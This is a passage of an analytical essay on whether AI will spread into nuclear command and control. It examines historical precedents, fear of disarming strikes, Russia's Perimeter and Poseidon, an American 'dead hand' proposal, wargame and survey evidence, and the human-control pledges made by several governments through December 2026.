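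The two explanations are hard to separate completely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Powell considered nuclear weapons militarily useless because they are so horrific that no sane leader would use them. In his view, the taboo is part of the reason they are useless.

Goddard and Larkin's *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) reviews newer evidence, much of it from surveys. In one set of experiments, people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel preferred conventional weapons when all else was equal. They were willing to support a more effective nuclear strike, but less so as civilian deaths rose. Other researchers reran one experiment with added questions and arguments about law and ethics, and found that norms against targeting civilians restrained people more than the original study had suggested.

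The review also separates an objection to nuclear weapons as such from an objection to killing civilians. A small, accurate nuclear weapon would weaken the second objection but not the first. Objections to AI divide similarly. Someone who opposes AI in missile warning because it makes mistakes should drop the objection if it stops making them, but someone who thinks a person must answer for a decision to kill millions would object even to a perfect machine. The officers Lushenko surveyed trusted AI more when it was precise and had outside regulation, so many of them might accept better systems in missile warning. The objection based on human responsibility applies most clearly to the decision to launch.

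A movement against AI in warning centres would also have less evidence to show the public than the 1950s protesters against nuclear testing, who could point to radioactive strontium in milk. A machine-learning model inside a secret facility leaves no comparable trace for outsiders to find.

### A bomber with a crew

Conventional forces commonly used uncrewed aircraft by 2016, but General Rand said that year that the Air Force planned to crew its new B-21 bomber. He wanted a man in the loop particularly for the nuclear mission, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

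Rand mostly stated a preference, but others have given reasons. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an enemy could hack an uncrewed nuclear aircraft, or that its owners could lose control of it. In a crisis, nobody on board could notice that something was wrong. Uncrewed aircraft are attractive because they could refuel in the air and, with no crew to tire, stay up for days or even weeks.

Uncrewed aircraft are the closest parallel to AI among the refused technologies, because they were already ordinary in conventional war and the Air Force still kept them out of its nuclear forces. The worry about nuclear weapons also affected conventional forces, because it helped to put a crew in the B-21, which will fly conventional missions too.

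However, Rand rejected only uncrewed aircraft that would carry nuclear weapons around before anyone had ordered their use. Nuclear cruise missiles have flown without crews for decades. The Air Force has also said the B-21's design can accommodate flight without a crew, so a later general could change the policy without starting a new bomber. Russia has chosen differently with its uncrewed Poseidon torpedo, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers.

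### Floppy disks until 2019

Until June 2019, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, a network that carried messages to American nuclear forces, relied on eight-inch floppy disks. GAO reported in 2016 that the system used these disks and an IBM computer from the 1970s, and that spare parts were hard to find. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage but kept much of the old equipment.

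Nuclear command kept its old storage system because it worked, its operators knew how to repair it, and it had no internet connection for a hacker to exploit. Replacing it would also have meant testing and certifying something new. Nobody had set out to ban modern storage. More broadly, Hays writes that many NC3 components use analogue technology that the Pentagon is only now replacing, and that the digital replacements are vulnerable to cyberattack in ways the old ones were not.

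The disks show that nuclear forces can adopt new technology decades after ordinary offices do, even when they have no objection to it in principle. The Air Force eventually replaced the disks, so they are not evidence that such delays last forever.

### Locks the services did not want

Permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, differ from the other cases because civilians added them as a barrier. In December 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft ready for take-off with American nuclear bombs attached. In one case, only one American soldier with a rifle stood between an allied pilot and a nuclear weapon. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

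Many officers disliked the coded locks because a lost code or a broken radio link could leave them with useless weapons in the middle of a war. Tannenwald counts the locks among the steps that senior officials under Kennedy and Johnson took to restrict the use of nuclear weapons. The Navy resisted longest, arguing that a submarine cut off from its commanders must still be able to fire. Its missile submarines had no comparable coded control until the 1990s.

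Having the device did not guarantee that anyone used it as intended. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force set the launch codes for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that a missing code would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the Air Force followed the rule on paper but defeated its purpose. If a rule required people to check an AI system's warnings, they could likewise follow it on paper without really checking.

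The locks have nevertheless lasted for more than sixty years. The officers who had objected to them eventually left, and younger officers learned to use them as part of the job. The same turnover that is supposed to bring AI into nuclear forces can therefore also make a restriction seem normal. A rule against relying on AI would be harder to enforce than a lock, which physically prevents a bomb from arming without the code. The rule would depend on thousands of people continuing to follow it when the software is convenient and they are short of time.

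### Which cases contradict inevitability?

The long use of floppy disks and the Navy's late adoption of locks are not evidence against inevitability, because we would expect such delays if every technology reached nuclear forces eventually but slowly. Keeping the B-21 crewed is a refusal, but that refusal is ten years old, and the test proposed earlier for the claim that nobody can prevent adoption set a period of fifty years.

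The Army's nuclear weapons are better evidence because they spread so far before the spread stopped. Dulles and Radford were wrong about where it would end, even though they had more power than almost anyone to make their prediction come true. But here too only 35 years have passed, and people can revive a discarded idea. Army Times' *Should the Army Bring Back the Pentomic Division* (2025) points out that drones now pose the same dilemma atomic bombs once did, since troops who gather in one place are an easy target.

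The non-use of nuclear weapons has lasted 81 years and would pass the test easily. But the nuclear states have kept the weapons and plans for using them, so the restraint applies to using the technology and not to having it. A comparable outcome for AI would be nuclear forces that have a great deal of it but never let it decide to launch.

The table puts these cases beside the earlier ones. An adoption does not count against inevitability, but it does not confirm it either.

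| Technology | Already ordinary in US conventional forces? | Did the officers affected want it? | Main push | Outcome | Counts against inevitability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence computers (SAGE) | No | Divided | Soviet atomic bomb | Adopted | No |
| Ballistic missile | No | Mostly not | Hydrogen bomb, civilians, Soviet missiles | Adopted after delay | No |
| Computers for war planning | No | Air Force yes | Size of the arsenal | Adopted | No |
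| AI for targeting plans (SAPE) | No | Apparently | Mobile Soviet missiles | No known use | Weakly |
| NORAD's standard computers | Bought for both at once | No | Central standard | Adopted | No |
| Nuclear weapons for ground troops | Spread from nuclear to conventional forces | Leaders yes, many others no | Budgets, Soviet numbers | Adopted, then reversed | Yes, by analogy |
| Uncrewed B-21 | Yes | No | Endurance | Refused so far | Yes, if it lasts |
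| Modern data storage | Yes | In no hurry | Scarce spare parts | Adopted after delay | No |
| Coded locks | No | Mostly not | Civilian leaders | Adopted after delay | Indirectly, as a barrier that lasted |

American conventional forces had the technology first, or got it at the same time, in only three of the nine cases. The Joint Chiefs imposed the standard computers, the Air Force has so far refused to fly its bomber without a crew, and it took decades to adopt modern storage. None of the three cases involved nuclear officers asking for a technology because they had grown used to it elsewhere.

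Three cases are weak evidence. Even if all three had ended in permanent refusal and were a random sample, they would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with nuclear forces adopting as many as 63% of such technologies. They are not a random sample, since people remember the technologies that succeeded. Suppose nuclear forces considered twenty technologies, adopted ten and refused ten, and historians wrote about nine of the adoptions but only three of the refusals. A reader would conclude that nuclear forces adopt 75% of the technologies they consider, when the true figure is 50%. SAPE shows how easily an abandoned project can drop out of the record. Someone looking for refusals can also overcount them by including projects that failed or ran out of money.

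Changing labels add another distortion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an "AI effect", in which people stop calling something AI once it works. Chess programs, for example, were once a test of machine intelligence and are now ordinary software. If the same happens in nuclear forces, officials could keep saying they had refused AI while using systems an earlier generation would have called AI.

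Unlike learned software, all the computers in the table followed rules that people had written. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues listed weaknesses particular to learned systems, including that an enemy can craft false data that a neural network will misidentify with high confidence, or tamper with the examples it learns from. These weaknesses give nuclear forces better reasons to refuse learned systems than they had to refuse computers. But learned software is also harder to remove once it has spread. In 1991 the Army knew which of its shells were nuclear and could ship them home. A commander who wanted to withdraw AI from missile warning would first have to find it in the software of every system that supplies the warning centre.

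## Fear of a disarming strike as a rival explanation

Fear of a disarming strike could give officers a reason to let AI launch nuclear weapons, while familiarity with AI in conventional war gives them little reason to. Such a strike aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, or its means of commanding them, before the enemy can fire back. A government that expects one might accept software it would otherwise think reckless, even if its army hardly used AI.

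Horowitz generalizes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, predicting that the more confident a nuclear state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. Leaders who are sure of their second-strike capability can wait for another sensor to confirm a warning and, if they have to, retaliate after the warheads land. An AI system that saves them two minutes but sometimes fails is of little use to them. Leaders who expect to lose their missiles or their lives within half an hour would value those two minutes far more, and might accept the failures.

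He offers this as theory, since there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces. The theory also applies mainly to risky uses close to the launch decision. A state that felt perfectly safe might still buy maintenance software to save money.

A government that fears a disarming strike wants an arsenal that will survive one, and AI is only one way to get it. China has dug more than 300 new missile silos since about 2020, which gives an attacker many more targets. From 1961 to 1990, the United States kept an Air Force general in the air day and night, ready to order retaliation if a Soviet strike destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Neither measure handed a decision to software. Horowitz accepts that larger arsenals or better launch vehicles could reduce the need for dangerous AI, so his argument better explains why a fearful government would act than why it would choose AI.

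### How conventional AI could frighten a nuclear state

Mobile missiles survive because an enemy cannot tell where they are. Drones can watch a region for long periods, and software can combine their video with other intelligence fast enough to follow a launcher almost in real time. Submarines also survive by staying hidden, but some have to pass through narrow stretches of sea, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where an enemy could place sensors in advance. AI could also suggest where to search and help keep track of a faint contact. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean project aimed to gather ocean data and train software to track targets better than people can.

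Shanahan considers widespread tracking of this kind especially destabilising. A state that stops trusting its forces to stay hidden has more reason to fire first in a crisis, and he thinks the problem gets worse if either side has also automated its decisions.

An enemy that cannot find the missiles might attack the links used to command them. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues that the danger depends on how the network is built. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker who disables one hub can bring down much of the rest. A network of many small nodes with several routes between them is harder to break but slower and more expensive. Schneider expects a deliberate strike to be most tempting when the attacker is sure it can cripple a centralised network. Software that merges hundreds of sensor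 feeds in one place creates such a hub, so AI that a state adopts to feel safer could give its enemy a new target.

AI could also speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear losing before they have had time to think about nuclear weapons. Horowitz worries that this would push them towards launching on warning or predelegation, which means authorising lower-ranking commanders in advance to fire. But he points out that AI might instead give leaders more time to consider their response, if software recognises a missile launch sooner.

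All these threats come from a rival's hackers or its conventional AI, so a state could face them all even if it had no AI of its own.

### Why tracking is harder than it sounds

An attacker who has photographed a mobile launcher still has to hit it, and the launcher can move while the attacker's missile is in flight. Suppose the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres, a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If a nuclear warhead wrecks any launcher within three kilometres, it covers about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker would need at least 44 warheads to cover the circle. If the flight took ten minutes, the circle would be smaller and five warheads would nearly cover it. Roads and rivers limit where a launcher can go, which helps the attacker. AI can shorten the time between the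 photograph and the order to fire, but not the missile's flight. To do much better, the attacker would have to keep watching the launcher and correct the weapon's course on the way.

An attacker also has to destroy nearly every launcher at about the same time. If each launcher independently has a 95% chance of being hit, the chance of hitting all of them is about 8% for a force of fifty and about 60% for a force of ten. The same surveillance system could therefore frighten a small nuclear state far more than a large one. This calculation doesn't apply if a single attack can disable many launchers together, as a successful attack on their command network might, so leaders could reasonably worry more about their networks than about drones.

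Horowitz thinks submarines will remain hard to find because small underwater drones carry little power, have to stay quiet, and cannot send much information through water. Monitoring even the narrows that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors, and building them would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as AI. But Long and Green describe American successes in tracking Soviet submarines, which are a reason for caution about the view that submarines will stay hidden.

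A defender may fear a disarming strike once it seriously doubts that its nuclear forces can stay hidden, even though an attacker would need to be almost certain that its tracking works before launching one. Governments keep their successes in tracking secret, so the defender cannot check whether its doubt is justified. If exaggerated talk about AI is enough to create that doubt, defenders could fear a disarming strike years before the technology makes one possible.

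### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the closest anyone is known to have come to automating a nuclear launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it was supposed to work. Once someone switched it on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker. Rockets would then fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

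Almost every part of this description is disputed. Andersen writes that the system would have launched all remaining missiles if it detected the flash and radioactivity of an attack, an account that gives the officer no role. David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but that the leadership kept people in the bunker. The blog Russian Defense Policy notes that, according to some accounts, the engineers considered the sensors but never included them. It adds that Viktor Yesin, a retired senior officer of the missile forces, described the rockets without mentioning any sensors. If there were no sensors, Perimeter was a very tough backup transmitter, and people decided when to use it.

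Its present condition is also unclear. Andersen quotes a Russian commander who said in 2011 that the system was on "combat duty" and a former commander who said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". Both men had an obvious reason to want Americans to believe that the system worked.

The motive is better established. War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand more than Ever*, by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want a similar American system, suggests that Perimeter was meant to discourage the United States from targeting Soviet leaders. It was also meant to let those leaders wait out a first strike, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. The second purpose fits the secrecy better. A system cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know it exists, and Perimeter became an open secret only in 1993, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still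 Active and Being Upgraded*. If the system was meant to reassure nervous leaders, its near-automatic retaliation may have made them less likely to fire on a false warning.

IEEE Spectrum's account, which goes back to the former Soviet missile officer Valery Yarynich, dates Perimeter to 1985 and links it to Soviet fear of President Reagan. But Soviet engineers were already flight-testing the command rockets in 1979, before Reagan took office, so the fear must have been older. Former Soviet officials described some of this fear in interviews for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) retells one general's memory of a 1972 exercise. Briefers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens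 and destroy 85% of the country's industry. When Leonid Brezhnev was asked to press a button, he trembled and asked whether this was "definitely an exercise".

The same fear led the Soviet Union to use a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators mostly fed it data that confirmed what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

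Habits learned in conventional war do not explain these systems well. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in computing, so if familiarity with computers were the cause, the Americans should have built Perimeter first. They also worried about losing their leaders, but they dealt with it by trusting people. They kept a general in the air, and presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Political culture may have shaped the choice. Horowitz argues that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers have a reason to prefer algorithms. The contrast is not clean, though, because in most accounts Perimeter also depended on an officer who could refuse to launch.

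### Poseidon

Vladimir Putin unveiled Poseidon, the uncrewed nuclear torpedo, in a 2018 speech about weapons that American missile defences could not stop. Horowitz notes that the torpedo could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years, and that experts have disagreed about whether it exists and how close it is to service. In October 2025 Putin said that Russia had tested it running on its own nuclear power unit.

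The fear behind Poseidon differs slightly from the fear behind Perimeter. Russian planners worry that an American first strike could destroy most of their missiles and that missile defences could then stop the rest. This seems far-fetched at present. Russia has roughly 1,500 warheads deployed on long-range forces, so about 150 would remain even if a strike destroyed 90% of them, and the United States has only a few dozen interceptors built to stop such missiles. The worry makes more sense if it is about the defences of the 2040s.

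Poseidon is only weak evidence for the fear explanation, since Russia may also have wanted prestige. Horowitz expects most states to reject uncrewed nuclear vehicles because they want to keep control of their weapons, though he admits that Russia is a large exception. He also thinks such vehicles could help a state with few weapons, because a drone that stays out for months may be a more reliable means of retaliation than a crewed craft that keeps returning to a base the enemy can bomb. By that reasoning, North Korea has more to gain than Russia. In March 2023, it announced that it had tested an underwater nuclear drone called Haeil. Outside analysts doubt many of its claims about the drone, but heavy use of AI in North Korea's army is not a plausible explanation for the project.

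### A proposal for an American dead hand

McGiffin and Lowther, who both taught nuclear strategy to Air Force officers, first made their case in 2019, in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*. They were concerned about time, and quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, a fifth of the time a land-based ballistic missile takes. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance and leave an AI system to detect an attack, pick the matching response and give the order. Such a system would go further than Perimeter because it would assess the attack and select the response itself.

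The article listed other responses to shrinking decision time. The United States could put its missiles on trucks and trains so more would survive, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or station missiles close enough to Russia and China to give them equally little warning. McGiffin and Lowther wrote that their main concern was the problem itself, not which remedy the country chose. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) said that the article's title was deliberately provocative and that most of the reaction was critical.

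At a conference that September, Shanahan refused with the words "No. We do not." *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2019) reports that he called nuclear command "the ultimate human decision" and said the technology was immature. The Pentagon AI centre he ran was starting with safer work, such as predicting breakdowns in helicopter engines, and had no part in modernising NC3. Horowitz suggests that confidence in America's ability to retaliate may be one reason senior officials have shown so little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear work. Shanahan's stated reasons concerned responsibility and testing, which sounds more like professional culture than confidence in retaliation.

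In the later War on the Rocks article, Lowther and McGiffin added a manual mode, in which the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the option he had chosen before the crisis, but leave the decision to him. In a crisis he could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy he had done so. To prevent mistakes, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before any data went forward, and people would step in if they disagreed. Even with different designs, algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks could easily make the same mistake. The proposal also does least for submarines at sea, the most important part of the arsenal, because they do not have to fire within six minutes. It is a better answer to the question of who would give the order if the president and his successors were dead.

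### Players who gave up control

A wargame offers more direct evidence that fear can lead people to automate. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and laboratories in several countries. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half were senior professionals. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in the region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear attack.

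The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four conditions, which differed only in what the teams were told about hacking. Some teams were told they had a cyber weapon that would probably temporarily stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Some were told the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Others were told both or neither.

No team that had a vulnerable command system but no cyber weapon used nuclear weapons in either scenario, and 60% of the players on these teams in the first scenario said the vulnerability had made them more restrained. Having the cyber weapon was what emboldened players. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams with the cyber weapon and no vulnerability used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of the teams with both. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent roughly six and three teams.

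More important here, many vulnerable teams also turned to predelegation or automation so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating. One wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another gave local commanders authority to launch if the neighbour attacked with nuclear weapons or merely succeeded in attacking the command network, and planned to tell the neighbour so. Schneider and colleagues do not count the teams that chose automation separately from those that chose predelegation, so their article cannot show how common automation was.

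The players turned to automation within about three hours, with no shared history of relying on AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this takes a generation of changed habits. But the game made the fear of a disarming strike unusually strong. The researchers deliberately described a cyberattack that could disable the whole nuclear force, a scenario they consider unlikely for any real state without a highly centralised system. It is also easier to order a dead hand on a form than to ask engineers to build one and then live with it.

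### Would an automated threat work better?

A government could also automate its weapons to bully others, even if its own arsenal were perfectly safe. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea, which comes from the game of chicken. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who threatens nuclear war may be bluffing, but a computer programmed to launch would carry out the threat even if doing so was suicidal.

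The British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin first gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops, then explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if it did. In one version he kept the decision for himself, and in the other he had handed the launch to an AI system connected to Russia's warning sensors. The first survey stated outright that a computer would make the final decision, but the later two left this out to make the test harder. Members of the public saw one version of the explicit threat, while members of parliament saw both in random order.

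| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of parliament, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO defied the threat | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| Less support for defying it | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 0.18 on a seven-point scale |
| An accidental launch seemed more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

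The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the most puzzling. They put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% whether a person or a machine would decide, yet about nine percentage points fewer of them were willing to defy the machine, a difference of ten or eleven people out of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when the decision was up to a computer nobody could bargain with, or that an unprecedented threat would have given them a better excuse for backing down.

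The gain is small, since moving from a vague threat to an explicit one already accounted for about 70% of the total effect on the politicians' willingness to resist. The experiment also avoided a serious difficulty by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real leader would have to prove it, and the enemy would suspect a hidden off switch. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on secure arsenals to keep AI out of launch decisions, because a state confident that its arsenal is secure could still find automation useful for offence.

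### Which states should move first?

If culture is the cause, the states with the most AI in their conventional forces should be the first to put it into their nuclear forces, whereas if fear is the cause, states that doubt they could retaliate should be the first. Horowitz names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that might be tempted to do the same. He sees Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons as consistent with his argument, since Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's. The ratings below are rough judgements.

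| State | AI in conventional forces | Fear of a disarming strike | If culture is the cause | If fear is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Low | Early | Late |
| Britain | Middling | Low while its submarines stay hidden | Middle | Late |
| Russia | Middling | Fairly high | Middle | Early |
| Pakistan | Low | High | Late | Early |
| North Korea | Low | High | Late | Early |

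Pakistan and North Korea provide the clearest tests because the two explanations' predictions differ most for them. Britain could also become a good test. Its nuclear force depends entirely on submarines, and normally only one or two are on patrol, so a breakthrough in tracking submarines would quickly make its leaders fear a disarming strike without changing its officers' habits.

So far the public record seems to support each explanation for different uses of AI. American nuclear forces have the most documented AI, but they use it for support work and merging sensor data, where Horowitz's argument predicts little. Russia and North Korea have made the boldest moves towards automation near the launch decision, as the fear explanation predicts. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for automatic retaliation, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* notes that it also threatens nuclear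 use when a serious attack on strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon". That policy gives the government a strong reason to want software that claims to predict such attacks.

The evidence does not settle whether fear is the right explanation, though. The United States publishes far more than the others, so it would appear to lead in ordinary uses even if it did not. The Russian and North Korean evidence concerns automation, much of it old or unproven, and none of it shows software that learns. Both countries are also autocracies, and distrust of their own officers would explain the same behaviour. China could help to separate these explanations. Its growing arsenal should make it less afraid of a disarming strike, so if it still moves early towards automated launch, its form of government or its conventional AI would be a better explanation than fear.

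The order of events would again be the best evidence. A state moved by fear should turn to AI in its nuclear forces soon after a rival improves its tracking or cyber weapons, and should lose interest once it has more missiles or quieter submarines. Neither change should affect the decision if the state is moved by habit. Historians may one day be able to check this in archives, as they have begun to do with Perimeter.

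### How the two causes could work together

One country's use of AI in conventional forces can lead another to put AI in its nuclear forces. If American officers used AI to hunt mobile launchers in a conventional war, Pakistan or North Korea might automate its nuclear retaliation in response. AI would then have spread from conventional to nuclear forces even though no officer had brought habits from conventional work into a nuclear job. Researchers who looked for cultural change only among American missile crews would miss this effect.

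Culture can also affect how afraid people are and how they respond. Staff who have watched AI find thousands of targets may overestimate how well an enemy's AI could find their submarines. About 30% of the wargame teams that had no cyber weapon wrote one into their plans for the second scenario, which suggests that people readily believe in such tools. Older officers might respond to a threat by asking for more trucks and radios, while younger ones might respond to the same threat by asking for software.

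The switching model used earlier for path dependence can show how the two causes add up. Let *f* be the extra value that frightened leaders see in the shared AI system. The nuclear force now joins that system when

*x* > (*d* + *c* − *a* − *f*) / *b*,

where *x* is again the share of conventional forces that depend on AI, *d* the value of a separate system, *c* the surety penalty, and *a* and *b* the shared system's starting value and its gain from wider use. Take the same invented values as before, with *a* = 2, *b* = 10, *d* = 6 and *c* = 8, and suppose that 80% of conventional forces depend on AI.

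| Change | Threshold for *x* | Adoption at *x* = 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | No |
| Officers grow comfortable with AI and the penalty falls to 6 | 1.0 | No |
| Leaders grow afraid, so *f* = 3 | 0.9 | No |
| Both | 0.7 | Yes |

Here neither habit nor fear would have been enough alone, so neither can be singled out as the cause. For launch authority, where *b* is close to zero, a government facing the full penalty would automate the launch only if *f* exceeded 12. A very frightened government might reach that level. Horowitz expects that such governments would also be the least willing to sign an agreement against automated launch.

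## Whether commitments to human control can hold

The fourth premise is that nothing will long prevent habit and fear from bringing AI into nuclear forces. Since 2022, several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. How much these promises can prevent depends on their wording. A promise that covers only the decision to launch, for instance, leaves a government free to use AI in everything that leads up to it.

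### What each commitment covers

The American policy of 2022 has the widest scope. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration pledged to keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Warning officers and planners help inform that decision, so the policy seems to require a human at those stages too. Herbert Lin, who compares the pledges in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, is less sure that "the loop" extends to assessing warning data or recommending targets. Either way, the policy doesn't exclude AI. An officer who passed on a machine-learning system's assessment would arguably satisfy it.

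Britain promised in June 2022 that "human political control" of its nuclear weapons would continue at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems used. A prime minister who believed everything an AI system reported would still have political control. The following month, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper's wording was very close to that of the American policy.

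Presidents Biden and Xi went less far when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The Chinese version is almost the same but specifies human control "instead of AI". Both versions cover only that decision. This was the first such statement between the two countries, but it wasn't clear whether further talks would follow.

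In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress gives a nonbinding opinion, called a "sense of Congress", that AI could strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of warheads. Congress then states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the forces carry out a president's decision.

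*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while reserving launch decisions for people. Congress, however, praised AI for the *security* of warning networks, which might mean only defence against hackers. But the section doesn't forbid software that judges whether an attack is under way, protects only human actions taken after the president has decided, and sets no penalties. So the one measure here that Congress has enacted encourages AI in support work and planning, and at least partly in warning.

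A ban on automated launch would be stricter. Members of both parties proposed one in 2023, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version in its draft defence act for fiscal 2027. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made eight days earlier, to ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

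Small differences in wording could change which uses of AI are banned. A separate Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would bar the Pentagon from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Read literally, this might ban software that helps carry out a president's order, such as the AI that Major General Neuman wants for routing launch messages. The committee's wording would allow that software, because the president would already have made the decision.

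### What had changed by December 2026

The Biden administration left office in January 2025, and its posture review does not bind its successor. Later that year, Lieutenant General Gebara said that the president will always make the decision to launch, which suggests that the core of the policy survived. But his assurance covers only the launch decision, not everything that informs the president.

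Trump and Xi reached a new understanding on military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or which actions count as major.

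The understanding is broader than the 2024 statement but weaker. A nuclear launch is a major military action, so neither leader seems to have retreated on that point. But a rule that covers every military decision cannot require much of the person involved in each, at least if it is compatible with the pace of American targeting in Iran.

Lin's account of the nuclear states that have made such commitments covers the United States, Britain, France and China, but not Russia. Putin did join Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in declaring that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) does not include AI among the subjects of the declaration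 it goes through. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Russia, which built Perimeter and Poseidon, therefore seems to have made no written promise about AI comparable to those of the other four states.

The proposed American ban was not yet law in early December. On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a Senate vote on a large bill that might include the defence act. Negotiators had not released the text and were still arguing about funding for the war with Iran, as Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*.

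The Pentagon wants to revise its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He expects such policies to change more often than they used to. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Such a weapon would act on missile-warning data in the first moments of a possible nuclear attack. The nuclear pledges would not cover it, because they concern a country's use of its own nuclear weapons.

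| Commitment | Support | Warning | Planning and advice | Delivery vehicles | Launch authority | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | Not covered | Human required, on a natural reading | Human required, on a natural reading | Unclear | Human required | Policy of a past administration |
| British pledge, 2022 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Political control required | Political control required | Government policy, not law |
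| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Human required | Political statement |
| Section 1638, 2024 | AI encouraged | AI encouraged for network security | AI encouraged | Must not weaken safeguards | Human action required | Law without penalties |
| Senate committee's ban | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | AI decision prohibited | Draft |
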